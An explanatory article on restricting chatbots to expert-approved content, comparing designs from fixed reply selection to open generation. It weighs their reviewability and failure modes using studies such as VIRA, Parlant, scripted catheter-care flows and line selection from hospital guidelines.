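# Restricting language models to approved content: what is gained in checkability and lost in capability

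## What it means to limit a model to approved content

Restricting a language model to approved content means that a chatbot or similar system can send users only text that a named expert or body has already accepted for them to read, or replies built from such text. Approved content might be a hospital's guideline on fever or a city's page on tenants' rights. An approved library is a finite, versioned set of approved replies or passages that an operator keeps. The model may select from the library, copy from it, reword it or write new text based on it. Each step gives the model more freedom, so it can answer more questions, but people can check a smaller part of its output in advance.

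Chatbots were limited to approved content before large language models existed. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, describe conventional chatbots as programs that match a user's question to a predetermined response and follow set paths through preapproved content. Large language models can instead write a new reply to any question, so there is no longer any assurance that someone has read the reply before the user sees it.

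### How a model writes, and why it can be wrong

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token marking the end comes up. The probability of a reply of N tokens, y₁ to y_N, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

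P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

Nothing in this loop compares the sentence with a source or with the world.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and post-training, in which they refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs they want. It also reports that most experts agreed such systems could not yet avoid false statements in their text "with very high reliability."

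*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucinations as content that is fluent and syntactically correct but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. The distinction between inaccurate and unsupported matters for approved content because a sentence can be true and still have no support in the documents the experts signed.

Why should fluency and falsehood go together? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. The form of a birthday is easy to learn from examples, but no pattern in other people's birthdays predicts this one. Their proof ties writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. For a model fresh from pre-training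 they show that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate when its probabilities are used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after pre-training. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the subtracted terms are small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

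Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain. But most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who optimises for them rewards guessing.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to the question, often by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the model then writes its reply with those passages in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces hallucination, but point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. Stanley and Lettie add that the model may mischaracterise the documents it receives. They also describe New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023, which gave answers that conflicted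 with the city's own policies. Some of those answers could have led users to break the law.

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else. This limits what it can answer, and theoretical work they summarise suggests that such limits are hard to remove without introducing errors: for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

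### Five designs in order of freedom

Several designs fall between a fixed database and a model that writes freely. The strictest is selection, in which the model chooses a whole approved reply and the system sends it unchanged except for filled slots, such as a name or a date.

In verbatim extraction, the model points to passages in an approved document and ordinary software copies them exactly. Software must do the copying because a model told to copy may still change a word, as *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) notes. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by numbering the lines of hospital guidelines. Their model returned line numbers, and a program fetched the lines.

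In paraphrase, the model can reword approved text before the user sees it. In grounded generation, which is RAG over an approved collection, the model writes a new reply from the documents it receives. In open generation, the model writes its reply token by token and doesn't have to keep to any approved text.

The step from verbatim extraction to paraphrase is the largest. Under selection and verbatim extraction, people wrote every word that reaches the user, except for what fills the slots, and software guarantees this. From paraphrase onwards, the model writes the words and the approved text is only an input. Broader classifications can hide this difference. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) compares rule-based, retrieval-augmented and generative health chatbots, and its middle category includes both systems that return a stored answer and systems in which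 a model summarises or paraphrases it. A reviewer can read the output beforehand only in the first kind of system.

In the table's example, an adult user has written that their temperature is 38.6 °C. The approved sentence is "If your temperature is above 38 °C, seek medical attention now." This sentence is invented and is not medical advice.

| Design | What the user might read | What could go wrong |
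|---|---|---|
| Selection | If your temperature is above 38 °C, seek medical attention now. | The system sends the same reply to a parent asking about a child, for whom a different threshold applies. |
| Verbatim extraction | If your temperature is above 38 °C, seek medical attention now. | In the leaflet, a heading limited the sentence to patients on one treatment. The copied line arrives without the heading. |
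| Paraphrase | With a temperature of around 38 °C, you should see a doctor soon. | "Above" has become "around", and "now" has become "soon". |
| Grounded generation | At 38.6 °C you should seek medical attention now. Take paracetamol while you wait. | The advice on paracetamol appears in no approved document. |
| Open generation | A fever of 38.6 °C is usually mild. Rest, and call a doctor if it passes 39.5 °C. | The threshold is the model's own, and the reply contradicts the approved advice. |

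### Approved, fitting and true

People call replies "verifiable" when someone can check them beforehand or trace them afterwards. The first, narrower sense is the useful one here. A system is verifiable for a given property to the extent that a reviewer can establish, before any user reads a reply, that the replies it can send have that property. Being able to trace a sentence to its source after it is sent is traceability, which helps an investigator but comes too late for the user.

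The definition leaves the property unspecified. A user would care about three properties: that an expert approved the text, that it fits the question, and that it is true.

Whether content is approved depends only on its text. A reviewer can decide this by reading the library once, and software can enforce the limit by blocking any other text.

Whether a reply fits depends on the question, and the reviewer sees only the replies. In British guidance on fever, for example, the right advice can depend on a baby's age in months. According to NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Fever / High Temperature (Babies aged under 3 months)*, a health professional should see any baby under three months with a temperature above 38 °C, unless the baby has had vaccines in the last 48 hours. Healthier Together, another NHS source for parents, puts the figure at 39 °C for babies of three to six months and recommends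 care at home if none of its warning signs is present. The same reply, based on the 38 °C threshold, therefore suits a ten-week-old but misleads the parent of an otherwise well five-month-old at 38.4 °C.

The same gap appears in measurements. In the line-number system that Ive and colleagues built, every word came from a hospital guideline, but three clinicians among the authors rated 4.2% of the answers to 96 questions as irrelevant and found minor omissions in 8.3%. Exact copying could not have prevented any of those errors. The test was small, but the results were fairly encouraging, since the clinicians found no major omissions.

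Approved text can still be false, because experts make mistakes and correct advice goes out of date after they have signed it. Healthier Together prints the date of its last review, 20 December 2024, which shows when somebody checked the page but not whether anything has changed since. Approval is good evidence of truth, probably the best that most users will get, but a system that enforces approval does not ensure that the text is true.

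Limiting a model to approved text guarantees only that someone has approved what the user reads, and only if the model selects approved passages or extracts text from them verbatim. If the model rewords the text, nobody has approved the resulting sentence.

### How many replies a reviewer can read

Suppose an approved library holds 1,000 replies. Choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. This sharply limits capability, because in any one turn the system can distinguish at most 1,000 situations, however finely users describe theirs, and it has no good reply for the rest. The appeal for a reviewer is that the library is small enough for one person to read in a day. At 50 words a reply, it runs to 50,000 words, the length of a short novel.

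A model writing a 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ different strings, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, which is too many for anyone to read in advance.

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no competent model would produce, so the figure overstates the difficulty. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many continuations are realistic. Its "branching factor" is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, calculated from the average uncertainty of the model's choices. This was about 1.28 for one post-trained model answering science exam questions and 2.17 for another writing stories. Over 100 tokens, that means roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ and 4 × 10³³ effective replies to a single prompt. Reading the smaller set at one reply a second would take nearly 1,700 years.

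Many of these replies would differ only in phrasing, and testers can learn a lot from a sample of them. Operators can also make the model pick the most probable token every time, which in principle leaves one reply per question. But the possible questions are as hard to list as the possible replies.

Like open generation, paraphrase and grounded generation allow the model to produce replies that no one has approved. Putting approved text in the prompt makes some replies much more likely but doesn't by itself rule any out. An operator can avoid this by having the model write its rewordings ahead of time and asking an expert to approve them, but the model is then selecting replies from a larger library.

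The tighter designs also allow too many possible outputs to review individually, though the problem is milder. The acute-care guidelines from University College London Hospital that Ive and colleagues used average 73 lines. A reviewer can read 73 lines in minutes, but a model that may return any subset of them can produce 2⁷³ extracts, about 9 × 10²¹. Each extract contains only approved lines, but nobody has approved what it leaves out. Selection has the same problem over a conversation, since five turns drawn from 1,000 replies make 10¹⁵ possible sequences.

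### Six kinds of failure

- Fabrication: the reply contains a statement that no approved text supports. This requires a model that writes its own words, so selection and verbatim extraction exclude it, provided that software also controls whatever goes into the slots.
- Paraphrase drift: rewording changes the meaning. A model that shortened the guidance from NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde to "see a doctor if your young baby has a fever" would lose both the threshold and the exception for recent vaccines.
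- Selection error: the system sends an approved text in reply to a question it does not fit. The parenting site HerFamily reported a BBC test of two mental-health apps, Wysa and Woebot, in which the tester wrote about vomiting to lose weight and received the reply "Sounds like a lot going on!" As a stock phrase it is harmless, and a reviewer reading it in a list might well have passed it.
- Omission: the reply leaves out approved information that the user needed. A reader who sees only the reply has no sign that anything is missing.
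- No answer: the approved content holds nothing adequate, and the system declines, asks a question, refers the user to a person or lets the model generate. A refusal contains no false statement, but the user still leaves without help.
- Outdated source: the system reproduces approved text faithfully after the facts, the law or the medical advice behind it have changed. Exact copying preserves the old error as reliably as it once preserved the correct advice.

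## Choosing a prewritten reply or following a scripted path

The way a selection system matches messages to its library of replies affects how often it sends one that doesn't fit or finds none.

### From message to reply

A selection system usually works in six steps.

1. It interprets the message. A classifier may assign the message to an intent, which is a short label for what the user wants, such as "Does the vaccine impact pregnancy?" Other systems convert the message into numbers that represent its meaning.
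2. It finds candidates. A fast search narrows the library to a few replies, though a small library doesn't need this step.
3. It scores each candidate for how well it fits the message.
4. It compares the best score with a threshold. If the score is too low, the system uses its fallback, such as declining or asking the user to rephrase.
5. It fills any slots in the chosen reply.
6. It sends the reply.

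The first four steps run afresh on every message, so a reviewer can only estimate from tests how often they go wrong.

### Smart Reply and VIRA

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google system that suggested short answers to emails. The researchers started from a neural network that could write replies freely. The network's most likely reply could be ungrammatical ("your the best!") or too familiar ("thanks hon!"), so they limited it to a fixed set of replies. Software collected a few million of the most frequent sentences from users' anonymised emails and grouped them by meaning. Human raters then checked whether each reply belonged in its group, which is a much weaker form of approval than a doctor signing off on medical advice.

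The network still produced its replies token by token, but the search dropped any partial reply that wasn't the beginning of a reply in the set. A model built to write text can therefore also select from prewritten replies. When the search kept 128 partial replies at each step, 99% of the time it found the same best reply as scoring every reply in the set. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version, in which the search typically kept about 100 top-scoring replies and software then removed the redundant ones.

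A separate model first estimated whether a message called for a short reply, and the system offered suggestions for only about 11% of messages. It produced 12,900 different suggestions a day and helped with 10% of replies sent from mobile phones. Users saw three suggestions and could ignore them all, so a poor match did little harm. Kannan and colleagues thought it might be worth offering suggestions slightly too often. A poor match could do much more harm when a chatbot sends its choice straight to a patient.

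VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant, was one such chatbot. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and IBM Research launched it in July 2021 to answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines. According to Johns Hopkins' *Vaccine Information Resource Assistant (VIRA) Conversation Corpus*, VIRA generated no text of its own, and experts curated and reviewed everything it told users.

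The library grew over time. It started with 100 concerns and up to four replies to each, according to *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot* (Weeks, Sangha and colleagues, 2023). Fierce Biotech's news report on its unveiling, *No microchips here*, gives more than 150 concerns and more than 300 replies. By the time *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) described it, it covered 181 intents. The team had to keep adding intents because new variants and guidelines changed what people asked.

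VIRA first filtered out abusive messages and gave stock answers to greetings. A classifier then chose the most probable of the 181 intents. If its confidence was at least 0.296, software randomly picked one of the replies that experts had written for that intent, each no longer than 280 characters.

Gretz and colleagues tested the classifier on about 2,100 phrasings, nearly all of which crowd workers had written to express one of the intents. Its precision was 0.88, meaning 88% of the intents it returned were right. Its recall was 0.77, meaning it returned the right intent for 77% of all the phrasings. It returned a wrong intent for another 10–11% and no match for the remaining 12–13%.

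Messages from real users are harder to match, since nobody has asked these users to express an intent on the list. Gretz and colleagues therefore took 200 real messages that the classifier had matched to one of the more common intents, and replaced the intent with a random one for half of the messages. Three annotators judged whether each message and intent meant the same, and the classifier agreed with the majority 85% of the time.

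That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because random mismatches are easy to spot. If the annotators rejected all 100 of them, they accepted only about 70 of the classifier's 100 real matches. About three in ten confident matches may therefore have missed what the user meant, though the sample is small and a reply written for a similar intent may still help the user.

Overlapping intents cause some of these errors. VIRA's list had one intent for people with allergies, another for people allergic to penicillin and a third for people who had reacted badly to earlier vaccines. The message "I'm allergic, is it safe for me?" could fit any of them. A general reply on allergies might reassure someone who had reacted badly to an earlier vaccine, even though every word was approved. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found the same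 kind of overlap in a collection of group conversations.

### Why "none of these" must be a choice

Other errors arise when the library has no suitable reply and the system sends one anyway. The usual way of turning scores into probabilities makes this likely. If the replies have scores s₁ to s_n, the probability of reply i is

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_n))

These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of the n replies must get 1/n or more. They also depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose three replies score 4, 1 and 1, where a higher score means a better fit. The best one gets a probability of 0.91. If all three fit badly and score −1, −4 and −4, the best one still gets 0.91, so the two cases can't be separated by setting a threshold on the probability.

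If we add a fourth option, "none of these", with a score of 1, that option gets 0.87 in the case where every reply fits badly, and the best reply drops to 0.12. In the other case, the best reply still gets 0.87. The extra option lets the system judge how well the replies fit by comparing them with a fixed score.

In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three recent decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. When no listed option was correct, two of them, Jev and Liquid d1, still chose one every time, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

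Offering "none of the above" helped a great deal on easy lists, where the models chose it 93% to 100% of the time, but on hard legal lists they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, found a smaller benefit, with an explicit out-of-scope option reducing the share of out-of-scope requests that got through from 31% with a threshold alone to 19.5%. The option may also have very little effect. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models answering multiple-choice questions about videos gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero even when the correct answer was missing.

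A system therefore needs an "out of scope" option, but its developers also have to train the model to use it or test whether it does. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a way to do the training without collecting off-topic messages. Developers take a message whose intent they know, show the model a list of intents that lacks this one, and mark "out of scope" as the right answer.

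In the study of group conversations, language models also detected out-of-scope messages better when they had fewer intents to choose from. But the search that narrows the library to a shortlist can drop the right reply. The model is then correct to choose "None of these" from the shortlist, even though the library holds an answer.

Users can also make the choice themselves. When VIRA's classifier had low confidence, or when a user gave a reply a thumbs-down, the chatbot showed the three most likely intents and let the user say that none of them addressed the concern. This adds a step, but users know what they meant, and staff can learn from their answers which intents are missing.

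A list with several good answers causes a different problem. In one of Munot's examples, the question is which of two tennis players is older, and two of the ten candidate passages give the players' dates of birth. The user needs both passages, yet all three models give one a score above 0.90 and the other a score below 0.10. A chatbot built this way would tend to answer only half of a two-part question.

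Duplicate replies also split the probability among them. Munot gave the models lists of five identical options, and the average gap between the highest and lowest probability ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points. Even if the probability were split equally, each copy would get only 0.2, and a system with a threshold like VIRA's would send nothing, despite having five good answers. VIRA avoided this by scoring intents and grouping the alternative replies to each one.

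### Parlant: writing a draft, then finding a match

VIRA matched the user's message to a list of intents. Parlant, a software framework for building customer-service chatbots, has the model write a reply first and then looks for approved text that resembles it. Parlant's *Canned Responses* describes four stages:

1. The model drafts a reply in its own words, using the conversation, the operator's instructions and the results of any tools, such as a stock lookup.
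2. Software searches for the approved templates most relevant to the draft.
3. It fills the slots in those templates, which Parlant calls fields.
4. The model picks the template that best fits the draft.

In Parlant's example, a customer asks whether an item is in stock. The draft says that it is and offers further help. The customer sees only an approved reply: "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?"

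Comparing a draft with an approved reply is often easier than comparing a question with that reply, because two answers to the same question tend to look alike. If they don't, the operator can attach sample drafts, called signals, to a template to show what kinds of drafts the template should match. The operator can also limit a template to a particular procedure, which keeps the list of candidates short.

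An error in the draft can carry over into the choice of reply. If the model drafts "yes" when the item has sold out, the closest approved reply is "Yep, we have it", which is false.

Parlant can prevent some of these errors with its rule that a reply is "automatically disqualified" if a required field is missing. For example, if a "Refund processed" template has a field for the transaction number, the system can't select it unless the refund software has returned a number. The "Yep, we have it" template has no field, so the rule doesn't apply to it. An operator could fix this by adding a field that only a successful stock check can fill.

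How far the approved library limits the output depends on the mode that the operator chooses.

| Mode | What the model does | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Selects an approved reply | Approved text, or a message saying that nothing matched |
| Composited | Rewrites its draft in the style of approved replies, or writes text that joins approved fragments | Text that the model wrote in whole or in part |
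| Canned-fluid | Writes a new reply that resembles approved ones | Text that the model wrote |
| Fluid | Selects an approved reply if one fits well, and otherwise writes its own | Either |

Parlant's documentation uses these mode names inconsistently. *Canned Responses* lists three modes, including a composited mode that restyles the draft. *Message Generation* lists four, including a composited mode that mixes approved fragments with new text, a canned-fluid mode that imitates the style of approved replies, and a fluid mode that writes freely. In the older *Utterance Templates*, a model in composited mode reworded the chosen template. Operators can't tell from a mode's name how much of the text experts have approved, so they should test the installed version.

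Only strict mode counts as selection. An operator can use it only for sensitive subjects, such as payments, and leave the rest of the conversation in fluid mode. If several modes apply at once, the strictest one takes precedence.

Unapproved text can reach the user in several ways even in strict mode, and an operator who wants every word approved has to block them all. The model itself fills in any field whose name begins with "generative". A tool can return a complete candidate reply that nobody has read. The operator can also replace the fixed no-match message with code that generates one. Parlant normally generates the short acknowledgements, such as "Got it", that it sends while preparing an answer, though operators can supply their own.

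### What slots do to a review

Slots let a small library produce many messages. For example, the template "Take [dose] of [medicine] every [interval]" could have ten approved values for each slot. A reviewer would read 31 pieces, the template and 30 values, and the software could combine them into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 messages.

Approving the pieces separately does not rule out a dangerous sentence, because no one has checked the combinations. Each dose may be right for some medicine on the list, but a normal dose of one drug can be an overdose of another.

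A better method is to approve the values in rows, each listing a medicine, its dose and its interval. Ten rows give ten messages, and a reviewer can read them all. This works only if somebody can list the values beforehand. An account balance can be almost any number, so the reviewer has to check the software that looks it up.

### Scripted paths for catheter care

Reviewing replies individually does not check the order in which users see them. A scripted path fixes both the replies and their order. Developers often build one as a finite state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state holds a message or question, and the user's answer determines the next state.

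Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability*, built such a system at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul for cancer patients with a PICC, a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to a large vein near the heart. Two oncology nurses wrote the advice as trees of yes-or-no questions. For example, a patient who mentions fever is asked for their temperature and told to seek immediate medical attention if it is above 38 °C.

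The finished system had 30 scripts, each a state machine, with a total of 130 states and 72 branching points. The largest script, for bleeding, had seven states and four branching points. If no path loops back, that script has at most 2⁴ = 16 routes. Even if all 30 scripts branched as much, a reviewer would have 480 routes to read, compared with 10¹⁵ possible sequences when a system chooses freely from 1,000 replies five times.

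When a patient writes, a language model returns the name of the best-fitting script and a confidence score. If the score is 0.8 or higher, the system starts the script. Otherwise it generates a reply grounded in the hospital's educational materials. Within a script, keyword rules recognise a plain yes or no, and the model interprets anything less clear. If the model can't classify the patient's reply as yes or no, the system abandons the script and generates a grounded reply instead.

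The model writes its own confidence score, and Rafe and Das note that language models' stated confidence often tracks their accuracy poorly. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the script is right 80% of the time, and an operator has to measure the error rate at any threshold on real messages.

Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot. The first was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fine-tuned (trained further) on 50 sample dialogues. The second added retrieval from the educational materials, and the third also added the scripts. Three nurses, each with at least ten years' experience, read the versions' answers to 43 questions drawn from real patients' inquiries. Each nurse picked the best of the three answers to each question without knowing which version had produced which.

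At least two of the three nurses preferred the scripted version for 34 questions (79%), a statistically significant advantage over each of the other versions. Fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning with retrieval did not differ significantly. The nurses agreed only moderately, and all three chose the scripted version for just 20 questions.

They also rated each version on a scale from 1 to 5. The scripted version did best on most criteria, including 4.67 for how easily a patient could act on the advice. But it scored only 3.33 for efficiency, against 4.00 for the model with fine-tuning alone. One nurse complained of "so many back-and-forths" that ended with a contact number. Another noticed that if a patient answered "no" to a question about a symptom, the chatbot could immediately tell them to contact the hospital without explanation. Letting the system take several facts from one message, as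 Lee and colleagues suggest, could fix some of this, since patients wouldn't have to repeat a temperature they had already given.

The comparison is encouraging but has serious limits. All the materials, scripts and questions came from one hospital, and no patients took part. The scripted answers were noticeably longer and ran over several turns, so the nurses may have guessed which version they were reading. The retrieval version also performed poorly, with an average accuracy rating of 1.67. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hospital's leaflets were too brief and that the search supplied irrelevant passages. A better retrieval system might have narrowed the gap.

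In the study, after a script had determined the content of an answer, a final call to the model reworded it in friendlier language, which can change its meaning. The nurses therefore judged the model's version of the nurse-written text. Their preference supports asking the right questions in the right order, but it doesn't show whether they would have liked the scripts word for word.

Removing the language model altogether would make the system easier to review and might change its legal position. Marsfeldt and colleagues report that rule-based chatbots, which use only if-then logic and decision trees, do not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. But the system would lose much of its ability to understand patients who describe their problem in their own words.

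Scripts also take work to write and maintain. *Generative versus deterministic*, a guide to Google Cloud's chatbot software, says that fixed flows need more design time. Lee and colleagues expect their method to be limited in how far it can scale because it requires clinicians and developers to work closely together. Questions that the 30 scripts don't cover go to grounded generation, and Lee and colleagues leave measuring how often that happens to future work.

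## Copying approved passages word for word

Many organisations already have approved text in their guidelines, policies and manuals. Verbatim extraction copies passages from these documents, which saves the work of writing scripts or prewritten replies. Nobody has to predict what users will ask, because the model looks for relevant passages after they ask. Whether users read exactly what the experts approved depends on which part of the system does the copying.

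### Telling a model to copy, and looking the text up

A model told to copy sentences from a guideline still writes them token by token, so it can change a word.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions, and told the models to support every clinical claim with a verbatim quotation. The share of quotations that matched the guideline character for character ranged from 44.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Zhang and colleagues excused trivial mismatches, such as a changed capital letter or dash, and cuts that the model had marked with an ellipsis, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 69.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 97.4%. The remaining 2.6% of GPT-5.4's quotations, about 25 of 960, don't appear in the section it cited.

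Gemini 3.8 Flash got all 682 of its quotations right, but that doesn't guarantee it will always copy correctly. If errors occur independently, a model that miscopies one quotation in 230 would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 682 right.

In 2024, Matthew Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a method that removes the risk. They call it deterministic quoting, and it works as follows:

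1. Software splits the documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference, such as its title and section number.
2. A search finds the passages most relevant to the question, and the model receives them with their references.
3. The model writes an answer that contains quotations, each marked with its reference.
4. Software discards the model's version of the quoted text and keeps only the reference.
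5. It looks up the reference in the database and inserts the original passage. If the reference doesn't exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

The user sees the quotations on a blue background and the model's commentary on white, and the guarantee covers only the quotations. In a test of 60 cases from a private dataset, Invetech found hallucinations in the commentary in 2% of cases, compared with 12% for an ordinary RAG system. The share of queries answered rose from 83% to 88%, a difference of only three answers.

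The line numbers that Ive and colleagues used in *SafeLLM* work like these references, except that the user sees no commentary at all.

A lookup prevents miscopying but makes it harder to catch a wrong choice of line. Software can detect a miscopied word by comparing the copy with the document, but if the model returns the wrong line number, the software prints a perfect copy of the wrong line, which passes the same check. *Clean & Clear*, an earlier paper by the same group (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), contains an example, probably by accident. In a sample prompt, the question is how to define a hypertensive emergency (very high blood pressure with organ damage). Line 0 defines it and line 1 defines hypertensive urgency (very high blood pressure without organ damage), but the sample answer is "1". A working system that made this mistake would show a doctor an approved definition of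 the wrong condition.

Software can also repair a copy after the model has written it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) noticed that models' quotations often differed from the source by only a few words. Their software replaced each quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document if the similarity was at least 0.7. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

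Suppose a model copies "If your temperature is above 38 °C, seek medical attention now" but writes "below" instead of "above". The two versions share 10 of 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.83, so the software restores the approved sentence. But guidelines often contain nearly identical sentences for different age groups, and the closest match could be for the wrong group.

### Precision and recall

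Even if the wording is exact, the system may have chosen the wrong passages. Researchers usually test this by comparing the extract with a reference answer that an expert has prepared. They use precision and recall, as in the test of VIRA, but count words instead of intents:

precision = words shared by the extract and the reference ÷ words in the extract

recall = words shared by the extract and the reference ÷ words in the reference

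Suppose the reference answer has 40 words, and the system returns 50 words that include 30 of them. Precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75. The user reads 20 unneeded words and misses 10 needed ones. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here. F1 weights the two equally, although a doctor would usually rather read an extra line than miss a warning.

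Experts also have to decide which words belong in the reference, which can be hard. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) marked the relevant text in 100 passages from research papers. For one query, they reduced a 4,700-character passage to a single 92-character sentence, but kept 76% of another passage. The best system they tested, a small model trained for the task, had a precision of 65% and a recall of 45%.

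Results also depend on the prompt. When Recski and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage Mistral Small, a larger model, to select more text, its recall rose from 56% to 73% and its precision fell from 40% to 34%.

### Line selection in hospital guidelines

Ive and colleagues (2025) tested line selection on six guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH), using Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. The model found every relevant line in all six guidelines, a recall of 1.00. Precision, the share of selected lines that were relevant, averaged 0.43, ranging from 0.10 for the guideline on hot, swollen joints to 0.85 for the one on pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart.

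The perfect recall came from running the model five times on each question and combining the results, which can only add lines. When seven doctors tried the chatbot, it ran once per question, and they found one major omission in 39 ratings of its answers to set questions. The doctors took an average of 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions in the guidelines, and 34 seconds with the chatbot, including typing.

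*SafeLLM* tested the idea on a larger scale, with three sets of questions:

- 96 questions on UCLH's guidelines for acute care. Clinicians built the reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines.
- 50 questions on guidelines from Somerset NHS Foundation Trust, mostly about complications of cancer and its treatment. These guidelines average 438 lines, and clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words.
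- 500 questions on guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes national guidance. These average 881 lines. GPT-4o-mini generated the questions and answers, and human experts reviewed them.

In each case the model first chose one guideline. Ive and colleagues then compared four ways of extracting an answer from it:

- Copying: the model copies the most relevant sentences.
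- Line selection: the model returns only line numbers.
- Draft first, which they call JuniorDoc: the model answers from memory, as a junior doctor might. A second call to the model then copies the guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft.
- Minimal safe: the model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question and includes anything critical to safety. It labels each sentence with its purpose.

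Only line selection guarantees exact wording, because the other three methods rely on the model to reproduce the sentences. The table gives the average results for the UCLH questions with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and for the NICE questions with GPT-5-mini.

| Strategy | UCLH: words | UCLH: precision | UCLH: recall | NICE: words | NICE: precision | NICE: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
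| Copying | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 69 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Line selection | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 441 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Draft first | 118 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 193 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Minimal safe | 45 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 91 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

A doctor who reads 240 words a minute might need a 40-word answer from a UCLH guideline. With line selection, at the average recall, the extract contains about 38 of those words. But the average extract takes 27 seconds to read, and almost half of a typical one is surplus. With copying, the doctor finishes in 11 seconds but gets only about 33 of the 40 words. The extra 16 seconds seem worthwhile if the words that copying misses include a dose or a warning.

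The trade-off is much worse for the NICE guidelines. The average extract from line selection takes nearly two minutes to read, while the reference answers average 28 words, which take seven seconds. Recall is only five percentage points higher than with copying, and it doesn't account for the fact that a doctor in a hurry may well stop reading before reaching the relevant line.

Average recall also hides how the missing words are distributed. A recall of 0.83 could mean that every answer lacks a few unimportant words, or that one answer in six is missing altogether. The clinicians' ratings are more informative here. Three clinicians rated the UCLH answers from line selection and from the minimal safe strategy, without seeing the reference answers:

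| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Minimal safe |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Just right in length and content | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The minimal safe strategy left out something important in 16 of 96 answers, even though its instructions explicitly required safety-critical sentences. Its answer on treating pericarditis omitted follow-up with a heart specialist and the stomach-protecting drug that the guideline pairs with the main treatment. The copying strategy's answers had almost the same length, precision and recall, so they may have had similar gaps, but the clinicians didn't rate them.

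These results support line selection for short guidelines, with several reservations. The most serious is that the prompts differed in more than output format. For line selection, Ive and colleagues told the model to select the "MAXIMUM number" of relevant lines and to include any line it was unsure about, but for copying they told it to prefer the minimum. That difference alone could explain much of the gap in recall, as the Mistral result suggests.

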